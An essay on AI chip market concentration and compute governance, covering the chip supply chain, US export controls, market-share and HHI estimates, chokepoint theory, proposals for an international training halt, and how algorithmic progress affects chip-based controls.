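# AI Chip Market Concentration and Compute Governance

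## How AI chips are made and how governments use them to govern AI

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the large matrix calculations needed to train and run modern AI systems. The *AI chips* dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers more than 180 chip models, including Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). But only a handful of companies design the leading chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of them. Governments have begun to use this concentration to govern AI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and researchers have proposed tracking chips worldwide or limiting how many anyone may join together to train a model.

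The small number of companies that make AI chips may make AI easier to govern, because a government that wants to know who is building powerful AI, or to stop someone from building it, has only a few firms to deal with. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case at length, but also warns that governing AI through chips could centralise power. The same concentration may also harm governance. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that states and companies tend to restrict access to resources that are easy to meter and withhold, so that sharing is the exception. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that dominant firms have the money and the motive to buy political influence, which then helps them stay dominant.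 A government that relies on a near-monopoly to govern AI may also come to have an interest in preserving it.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia introduced the H100, a GPU with 80 billion transistors, in 2022, and analysts still use it as a unit for counting AI computing power. Nvidia designed the chip but owns no factory that could make it.

AI chip designers decide how to arrange the calculating units, the on-chip memory and the links between them. They often license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, the best known of which is Britain's Arm, and they use electronic design automation software, which comes overwhelmingly from American companies. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that software and circuit blocks are easier to move and use than factory machines, so this part of the supply chain may be harder to control over the long term. The designer knows exactly what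 the chip can do and who first bought it, but may not know where it ends up, because it often passes through distributors and server makers. A customer that wants its own chip but lacks the engineers can hire a design house to turn its specification into a design a factory can make, which adds another company between the user and the factory.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Its machines deposit a film of material on the wafer, project a circuit pattern onto it through a mask (lithography) and etch the pattern into the layer below, then repeat the sequence many times. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology with a "node" in nanometres. Smaller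 numbers mean more advanced manufacturing, but they no longer match the size of any physical feature on the chip.

A foundry knows the circuit layout, the number of wafers and who ordered them, but it has much less reason to know what the customer will do with the chips. ASML and the other toolmakers know which factories own which machines, and therefore roughly who could make advanced chips.

Each wafer yields many dies, the individual pieces of processed silicon. The processor die in a leading AI chip needs fast memory close by. Memory companies supply this as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. The foundry or a specialist assembly and test company then mounts the processor and HBM side by side in one package, connects them and tests the result. That company therefore knows the processor is paired with HBM, which is a strong sign that the product is meant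 for a data centre rather than a phone or laptop.

Server makers then install the chips in groups. Nvidia's own server holds eight H100s and draws about 10.2 kilowatts. Sastry and colleagues used that figure to calculate that a 20,000-chip machine announced by Amazon's cloud business would need more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A data centre for machines of this kind can cost several billion dollars, and its builder needs permits and a large supply of power.

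Most AI developers rent AI chips through cloud providers instead of owning them, so these providers are better placed than chipmakers to see how the chips are used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists what providers already record for billing and fraud detection: which types of chip each customer uses and for how many hours, how the chips are networked, and how much power and bandwidth they use. These records do not cover chips that a company runs on its own premises, and no one routinely adds up a customer's use across several providers.

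### What compute governance is

Compute governance means steering AI development by observing, allocating or restricting the computing power it needs. Sastry and colleagues divide its uses into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is the ability to find out who is developing and using advanced AI. A safety law for large models achieves little if the authorities never learn of violations. The cheapest method is to estimate a company's or a country's computing power from public information and satellite images. Governments can also require reports. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters, until a new administration revoked it in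 January 2025. Ansari criticizes such schemes for relying on figures the companies supply themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

More ambitious proposals include an international registry of AI chips and ways of monitoring workloads without exposing private data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that governments could be confident nobody was secretly training a dangerous system if they knew where nearly all AI chips were and could verify that those chips were being used for something harmless. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the paper acknowledges that the kinds of hardware suitable for AI could change.

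Allocation means changing who has how much computing power. Public computing programmes for researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union are a mild form. A government could also favour defensive uses of AI, such as protection against cyberattacks, or pool its chips with other countries in a joint project. It could even try to speed up or slow down AI progress overall by changing the supply of chips.

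Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule. The simplest response is to cut the offender off from chips or cloud services. This is also a change in allocation, and Sastry and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. Other ideas, such as limits on how many chips can work together or chips that need several parties' consent before a risky training run can start, depend on engineering that is still immature. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

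### Why governments choose compute

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to regulate any of these. One reason to focus on computing power is its importance to AI progress. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, because developers found that using more reliably produced better systems. Sastry and colleagues also describe four properties of computing power that make it feasible to control.

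A computing cluster that draws 25 megawatts is hard to hide, though a determined state could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre reveals little about the work done there, and most large data centres are not mainly for AI.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Two users also cannot have the same processing time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. Trained models are also hard to control, because once someone steals or publishes a model's file, many people can run copies on modest hardware. This is a large part of the argument for intervening earlier, while the developer still needs a big cluster to train the model.

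Inspectors can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed, memory and connections, whereas no one has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Compute is still only a proxy for danger, because a small specialised model can be dangerous while using little of it, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed for any given ability.

The last property is the concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues treat it partly as a support for the other three, since chips are easier to count and withhold when they all come through a few firms. The other three don't depend on it entirely, though. If fifty companies sold good AI chips, a large cluster would still use just as much electricity, and its owner could still switch it off. But a government would lose the short list of sellers and factories through which it can learn where the chips go and stop them before delivery.

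### Licences, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

American export law is the most important legal authority for stopping deliveries of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers it. Its basic tool is the licence requirement, which bars a company from sending a certain item to a certain place, person or use without BIS's approval. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, "sending" includes shipping an item from one foreign country to another, and even changing its user or use within one foreign country.

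An item can fall under American jurisdiction without needing a licence. Jurisdiction means that the export regulations apply, but whether they require a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, current jurisdiction over advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology extends to every destination, but only some destinations require a licence.

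Licence requirements apply when goods, software and technical knowledge change hands, which leaves gaps. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS long held that a data centre was not exporting anything when it let a foreign customer use its computers over a network. A November 2026 rule narrows that gap, but still does so by controlling hardware. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Ansari observes that export controls do not themselves provide a way to check who is using a chip, or whether someone has passed it on, once it has left the seller.

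The Entity List applies the licence requirement to named foreign companies, research institutes, public bodies and individuals. According to BIS's *Entity List*, these are parties that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote (BIS, 2025). Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications, so a listing is not quite a ban, although it can have the same effect for sensitive goods.

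On its own, the list would do little to restrict a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer, since the chip never enters the United States. An older rule extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods if controlled American parts make up usually more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations. But a newly made processor may contain no American parts, in which case this rule would not cover it.

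The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by covering products based on how they are made. A product must meet two conditions to fall under the rule. The first concerns production. *Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (BIS, 2024) defines a "direct product" as the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software. A chip can meet this condition if it is itself the direct product of controlled technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a single essential piece of equipment in a plant, that is a direct product of specified American technology. The equipment can have been built anywhere, and testing machines count too. The second condition concerns the product's destination or the parties to the deal, and it varies between versions of the rule.

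In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, to the Entity List. It marked them with "footnote 4", which applies a version of the foreign direct product rule to them. Foundries then needed a BIS licence to send chips to these companies, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

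Suppose that one of the two Chinese companies sends a design to a foundry in Taiwan, which would ship the finished chips directly to China. The foundry's production line includes a deposition machine from Applied Materials, an American company that supplies much of the world's equipment for this step. The machine is based on controlled American technology and the chip cannot be made without it, so the production half of the test is met. The foundry also knows that its customer is on the list, which meets the other half. The chips therefore fall under American jurisdiction, and because the customer is listed, the foundry must apply to Washington for a licence before shipping them. This version of the rule covers any product, so the chip's speed is irrelevant. The foundry also needs a licence to sell through an intermediary if it knows that the chips will go into equipment that the listed company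 has ordered.

The foundry has strong reasons to comply because it could hardly replace its American machines, software and servicing. If equally good tools were sold elsewhere, the same rule would cover far fewer chips. In this example, concentration among toolmakers constrains the foundry, and it would do so just as much if a hundred companies designed the chips.

The word "knowledge" weakens the rule, because a foundry that does not know who is really behind an order may ship the chips without applying for a licence. BIS has responded by putting more of the burden on foundries and on assembly and test companies. When one of them wants to export certain advanced processors, BIS now presumes that these are restricted chips for data centres unless the company overcomes that presumption.

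## How concentrated the AI chip market is, layer by layer

Concentration varies widely across the steps of AI chip production. One company builds all the EUV lithography machines, one foundry makes nearly all the leading processors, and three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Five companies design most of the chips, but one of them, Nvidia, accounts for about two thirds of the computing power. Ownership of the chips is more spread out, although a handful of cloud companies hold most of them.

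### Chip designers

Few chip designers publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers, mostly from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses company statements to split the revenue from AI computing products between chip models, then divides by estimated prices. Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, a design house, so the TPU estimate uses Broadcom's reported AI revenue, the likely cost of making each chip and the profit Broadcom probably adds.

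Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second with the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, published the resulting figures for the fourth quarter of 2025:

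| Designer | Sales (thousand H100-equivalents) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960 | 65.6 | 4,298 |
| Google | 976 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Total | 4,515 | 100 | 4,823 |

The last column gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. AI chip design scores about 4,800, and Nvidia alone accounts for almost 90% of that.

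In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's cumulative share of AI computing power sold since 2022 fell from 100 per cent early that year to 65 per cent at the end of 2025. The starting figure is misleading because the estimates for Google begin only in 2023 and those for the other chip designers in 2024. Nvidia may also have stopped losing share by the end of 2025. Its cumulative share falls only when its share of new sales is lower, and in the fourth quarter its share of new sales was about equal to its cumulative share.

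Google gained ground in 2026. In Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, which ended around the start of August, its shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the previous quarter to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful TPUs.

The whole market was also growing, at about 2.5 times a year. If that trend held, designers sold roughly 7.7 million H100-equivalents in the same quarter, and Google's share was about 26 per cent. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei also kept their combined share, Nvidia would have had about 61 per cent, for an HHI of about 4,500. This update is rough, but it fits with Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), which in November put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three fifths.

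### Why other estimates of Nvidia's share are higher or lower

Many published figures are much higher. Koh's *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (2026) cites industry estimates of around 80 per cent. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the share at about 90 per cent, and *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, by the market analyst Peddie, puts it at 95 per cent.

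Part of the gap probably comes from how each estimate treats chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Without Google's and Amazon's chips, Nvidia's share in the table above would be 89 per cent. Excluding them may be the right way to count what an ordinary buyer can choose from, since until recently both companies mostly rented out their chips instead of selling them. But it leaves out more than a quarter of the new computing power.

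Nvidia has a larger share of AI chip revenue than of chips because its chips are more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7, while Nvidia earns roughly $33,000 to $42,000 for each GB200, a chip from its Blackwell generation.

Concentration is lowest when measured by the number of chips shipped. *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), a forecast by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, puts Nvidia's 2027 shipments at 9.1 million chips, or 35.1 per cent of the total, and Google's at 8 million, or 30.9 per cent. Its growth rates imply 2026 shares of about 49 per cent for Nvidia and 22 per cent for Google. If the forecast is right, the HHI by units will be between 2,200 and 3,300 in 2027, depending on how the other designers divide the remaining third. Custom chips would also outnumber GPUs for the first time.

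Another approach is to compare Nvidia's revenue with its largest customers' spending. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculated that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026. Nvidia's revenue from such customers was $48.7 billion, equal to 26.8% of that spending, down from a peak of 33.2% three quarters earlier. However, the spending includes buildings and power equipment, so the fall does not necessarily mean these companies switched to other chips.

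### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI leaves out Meta's own chips, Microsoft's Maia, chips from Intel and the startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, and consumer gaming graphics cards, some of which can run AI models. Meta had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its chips by March 2026, although most were probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI believes the missing chips make up less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but describes its research on most of these companies as limited. Even if the missing chips made up a full 10 per cent, the HHI for designers would still be about 3,900.

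The estimates for the companies it does cover are also uncertain, typically by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two large revisions. In January 2026, new assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying and about Broadcom's profits raised the estimate of TPU computing power by 36 per cent. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own figure. Such errors matter a lot for studying Amazon or Google, but less for measuring overall concentration. If Google's sales in the table were wrong by a factor of 1.5, the HHI would be between about 4,400 and 5,300.

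A more basic problem is that H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical maximum speed. How well a chip runs a trained model (inference) also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A designer whose chips have unusually good memory could therefore matter more than its share of H100-equivalents suggests.

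### Foundries, packaging, memory and lithography

TSMC manufactures the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. If it made every chip in the table except Huawei's, it produced 97 per cent of the computing power sold in the fourth quarter of 2025. On that assumption, the HHI for foundries is about 9,400, nearly twice the figure for designers.

Even this may understate TSMC's share. Huawei also relied on processor dies from TSMC until the United States tightened its export controls, so some of the chips in Huawei's row may contain them. However, the table slightly overstates TSMC's share by omitting Cambricon, a Chinese designer that uses the Chinese foundry SMIC. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each with about a quarter of an H100's speed. Those sales equal about 29,000 H100s, compared with more than 10 million H100-equivalents sold that year by the designers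 Epoch AI covers.

Google's growth does not reduce concentration among foundries, since Broadcom orders the TPUs from TSMC. If Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon each had an equal share of their current combined sales, the HHI for designers would drop to about 2,400, but the HHI for foundries would stay at 9,400. The HHI by designer's home country would also be 9,400, since all four companies are American.

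TSMC is much less dependent on AI chips than the AI industry is on TSMC. AI chips bring in around a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). The rest comes from processors for phones, computers and other products.

TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, using a process called CoWoS. Specialist companies do some of this work too, so packaging is probably a little less concentrated than processor manufacturing. Because nearly every leading chip needs advanced packaging, analysts use it to estimate production. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's CoWoS allocations to forecast that TSMC would make about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Amazon later gave a total of 1.4 million, including chips from 2024, which was consistent with the forecast.

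SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory. A market with three suppliers has an HHI of at least 3,333, the score when their shares are equal. The memory market is therefore highly concentrated by the usual standard, but a buyer in a dispute with one supplier can still approach another.

Memory can run short even with three suppliers. New chips tend to need more of it. Nvidia's H200, for example, is essentially an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. DIGITIMES expects HBM to be one of the main limits on AI chip shipments in 2027, and reports that Nvidia is considering versions of its future Rubin Ultra chip with less memory. The other bottlenecks DIGITIMES lists are parts of the package and circuit board, such as a glass cloth that barely expands when heated.

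ASML is the only company that sells EUV lithography machines, so the market for them has an HHI of 10,000. Lithography as a whole is less concentrated because Nikon and Canon of Japan still sell older types of machines.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. If the five had equal shares, they would contribute about 1,000 points to the HHI. Their shares are unequal, so the real figure is higher, but ownership is still much less concentrated than design or manufacturing.

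Epoch AI found that Google owned the most AI computing power, thanks to its TPUs. Google is also the second-largest designer of AI chips. Nvidia mostly sells its chips to others.

Amazon owns its Trainium2 chips, but Epoch AI's rough guess is that the AI company Anthropic uses 60 to 90 per cent of them. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China.

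### Why so few challengers succeeded

Many companies are trying to sell AI chips, but very few have sold enough to affect the shares above. Peddie counted 108 developers of AI processors and expected only 25 to survive until 2030. Huxiu, citing figures from Peddie's research firm, gives a newer count of about 150 companies with more than 200 designs.

Graphcore, a British startup, raised about $700 million to develop an AI processor that kept most of a model's data in memory on the chip. The company won few large customers, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it in July 2024.

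Intel had far more money and its own factories, but it did little better. It bought the startup Nervana in 2016, then paid about $2 billion for a competitor, Habana, in December 2019 and soon dropped Nervana's chips. Habana's Gaudi chips missed a sales target of just $500 million in 2024. Intel then suggested it could sell 200,000 to 250,000 of the latest version in 2025, but by mid-year it had written off $361 million of Gaudi inventory.

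Groq, an American startup, designed chips that let AI models respond to users very quickly, and told investors to expect $500 million in revenue in 2025. That December, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder. Epoch AI calls the deal a quasi-acquisition and thinks Nvidia may absorb Groq's products.

One common obstacle was software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's collection of programming tools and ready-made code. Koh explains that a company that builds its products on CUDA ties its code to Nvidia, so switching is a nuisance even if another chip is cheaper or faster. A new chip company must therefore write a lot of its own software, then persuade customers to rewrite and test theirs.

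Nvidia's size and pace make it harder for challengers to compete. It earned about $102 billion from AI computing products in the year to January 2025, some 200 times Intel's revenue target for its Gaudi AI chips. Huxiu reports that Nvidia releases a new design almost every year and has a profit margin of about 75 per cent, roughly 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. A challenger that takes three years to develop a chip may therefore face a much faster Nvidia product than the one it set out to beat. Even AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs, had this problem. It released its MI325X at around the same time as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and demand was unexpectedly weak until AMD brought out a newer generation in mid-2025.

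Challengers also need manufacturing capacity, and according to Huxiu, Nvidia's long relationship with TSMC secures it a large part of the most advanced capacity. A startup with few confirmed orders can't easily reserve wafers, packaging and memory far in advance, and without a secure supply it will struggle to win large orders.

Large cloud companies can avoid most of these difficulties. Google, for example, writes much of the software that runs on its TPUs and can use the chips in its own products before any outside customer adopts them. Its orders are also large enough for Broadcom and TSMC to plan around.

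They also have a strong financial reason to try. Epoch AI cites an estimate that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. The chip has about two thirds of the H100's speed on paper, so Amazon pays around $6,000 for the computing power of one H100, which would cost more than $20,000 from Nvidia. Across more than a million chips, such savings can pay for a large engineering team, even if the software is harder to use. A startup may be able to build an equally cheap chip, but it has to find customers for it.

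AMD is the main exception among companies that sell chips to any buyer, but it has made less progress against Nvidia than its growth suggests. Its data-centre revenue, which includes sales of ordinary server processors, more than doubled to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, thought AMD might not be taking any of Nvidia's share of AI systems. At the end of 2025, AMD's chips supplied 5 per cent of the new computing power in Epoch AI's data, while those of Google and Amazon supplied 27 per cent.

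## When a concentrated market gives governments control

A monopoly gives a government control over what customers do with a product only if the government can order the monopolist to turn a customer away and the customer can't get the product elsewhere soon enough. A step in the supply chain that meets both conditions is a chokepoint. The monopolist's power to raise prices does not by itself give a government this control.

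Whether a government has a chokepoint depends partly on how long it needs the restriction to last. If a rival factory would take four years to build, a government could delay another country's AI programme by two years but couldn't sustain a twenty-year ban. A replacement can also be good enough even if it is worse than the original. Sastry and colleagues point out that buyers who can't get the best chips have an incentive to use larger numbers of weaker ones. They also cite an argument that factories could make advanced chips without EUV machines, though much less efficiently.

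To command a supplier, a government needs legal authority over it and officials who can use that authority. The HHI measures neither, since it is the same whichever country the sellers are in.

### Watching trade and blocking it

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. It argues that global networks for money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A government with authority over a hub can use it against other countries. It can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. It can also limit or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

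A government may be able to watch a network without being able to block anyone's access to it. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. It served about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 by 2016. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could obtain SWIFT's information and cut other countries off from the network. On the internet, American agencies collected large amounts of foreign data from American technology and telecommunications companies, even when allies objected. But the United States lacked the institutions to make those companies cut another country off.

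Farrell and Newman distinguish this power from the threat to close a large home market to foreigners, and from one country's dependence on another for a good. American chip controls go further than either, since they can stop a Taiwanese foundry from selling to a Chinese customer. A product can be important without giving any government this power. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no government can control the trade from a single point.

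For AI chips, a foundry's order records make the panopticon effect possible, and a refused licence produces the chokepoint effect. A government could require foundries to report every order without blocking any of them. The chokepoint is weaker for chips than for bank messages because a data centre needs the chip seller mainly when it buys. Its existing chips keep working if the seller refuses the next order, whereas exclusion from SWIFT hurts a bank at once because the bank needs SWIFT for every message.

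### The argument in five premises

The argument that concentrated supply makes AI governable has five premises:

1. Few firms make the chips.
2. Governments that are willing to act have legal authority over those firms.
3. The firms can tell what they are making and who will receive it.
4. Buyers under restrictions cannot find substitutes in time.
5. Advanced AI needs large numbers of these chips.

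If all five hold, those governments can find out who is able to build advanced AI and can stop some of them from doing so.

Market concentration is only the first of these premises, and the argument still holds if the market becomes somewhat less concentrated. Twenty chipmakers under one government's laws would be harder to supervise than one, but the government could still do it. The argument is weakened more if any other premise fails. For example, a firm that does not know who its customer is can obey every government order it receives and still supply the wrong people.

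Huawei bought TSMC dies through another company, which casts doubt on whether suppliers know who ends up with their chips. China is also trying to build its own supply chain, which tests whether substitutes can arrive in time. Governments must also be willing to act, and a dominant firm can lobby its government not to.

### Monopolies without control, and control without monopoly

If one company outside the United States made every AI chip in the world using only tools from its own country, its home government would have a nearly perfect chokepoint. The United States would have no control over the company unless that country cooperated. So it always matters which government has control. The United States would have little control over TSMC if TSMC did not depend on American machines and software.

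A government cannot always control a company based on its own territory. Farrell and Newman found that the European Union could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, because the EU's financial regulatory tools were fragmented.

Suppose fifty companies compete to design AI chips but all use the same foundry. No designer would have much power over prices, but a government that can command the foundry could still stop it from making any designer's chips. But competition among designers would make it harder to know who gets the chips. The foundry would have to investigate fifty customers instead of five, some of them new and little known. Each designer would have its own distributors and buyers, and a restricted buyer would need to deceive only one designer to get chips.

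If a dominant seller's chips are easy to resell, its government can control the original sale but may lose track of the chips afterwards. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon had the computing power of about 15.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If 1 per cent of that computing power were untraceable, it would equal 157,000 H100s, or about half the computing power of one of the largest data centres at the time.

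Rapid growth makes the chips already sold less of an obstacle to government control. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's sales make up about 60 per cent of everything sold to date. A government that gained full control of new production could therefore control most of the world's AI computing power within about a year. But the older chips would still be enough to train some models, and their share would stop shrinking if the government halted production.

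### Concentration as a governance asset

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the concentrated chip supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should actively preserve. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The paper examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided the risks were unacceptable.

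Barnett assumes an international agreement in which states ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. States would move all AI chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres and check that no one was using them for a banned run. They would track chip production so that only those data centres received new chips. They would also restrict research that could undermine the limit, such as work on distributed training or on more capable general AI. Each state would allow others to verify its compliance.

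People could keep using existing models during a halt. Barnett focuses on training because a leading model might take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and because no one knows how to prove that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. Slowing AI development or requiring certain safety techniques would need much the same monitoring as a halt. Rules based on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety policies might not need that monitoring.

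Concentrated supply makes new chips easier to track, because inspectors have few factories to watch. Barnett thinks this is much easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold, since smuggled chips may leave no records and states may refuse to open military data centres. If chip factories spread to many countries, governments would find the spread difficult to reverse. Barnett therefore recommends that states restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to countries likely to comply with a future agreement. Another proposal is to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from cloud companies instead.

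This argument is about factories and their suppliers. It gives little reason to protect Nvidia's share of chip design, because new designers that had TSMC make their chips would not add any factories for inspectors to watch.

Using this asset can also weaken it. Farrell and Newman expect countries that fear exclusion from a network to look for ways to depend on it less. They report that China's government seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Barnett's agreement would need China's cooperation, and inspectors would also have to cover any factories China builds in response to export controls. It is unclear how much the controls are driving China's effort to make its own chips. Sastry and colleagues note the view that China was seeking independence in chips well before the American controls of October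 2022.

### Better algorithms

Export controls cannot stop developers from learning to do more with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

This range is wide. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can reliably find any cluster of more than 1,000 chips. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, someone could train the model on an unmonitored cluster after about four years. If it falls sixtyfold each year, they could do so in less than 14 months.

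The top of the range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which examines how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed to match what leading models could already do. One summary of its data gives a 16-fold fall each year. Its author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found smaller gains of four- to eightfold a year within Meta's Llama model families.

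Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data. If so, Barnett's restrictions on research would have to cover work on data as well as algorithms.

Sastry and colleagues answer that companies with the most chips benefit from better algorithms too. As long as larger training runs produce better models, a small number of companies will probably build the best ones, and governments can regulate those companies through their chips. This answer is good if the danger comes from having a more capable model than everyone else, as in a military contest. It is much weaker if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because more and more people will be able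 to train a model that good. Controls on chips would then only delay the danger. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the computing power that governments can control to protect society from the models that they can't control.

Small developers may also benefit less from better algorithms than the yearly figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many individual innovations and found that most gave small savings that did not depend on the size of the training run. Together, they improved training efficiency less than tenfold, about a tenth of the total improvement at the levels of computing power used in 2023. The paper identifies two other changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

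Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how such a change can look like a steady stream of inventions. If a new method's advantage over an old one grows with the size of training runs, and researchers keep comparing models with the old method, then growth in computing power looks like algorithmic progress. Limiting chips would therefore also slow efficiency improvements. But the evidence for this comes from the first stage of training, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did not have enough data to test whether progress depends on scale.

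Regulators could also lower the limit on training as efficiency improves. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using tests of many different abilities. If a new model needed only a tenth of the computing power to match an older one, the panel could lower the limit. But each reduction would bring smaller and more numerous clusters under supervision. Barnett accepts that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. Barnett also thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would require some limits on research.

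Some specialised models need very little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The 2023 American executive order accordingly required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training used more than 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million from a cloud provider, so 10²³ would cost roughly $100,000. A government that monitored only the largest chip buyers would not detect a developer spending so little.

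### Training across many sites

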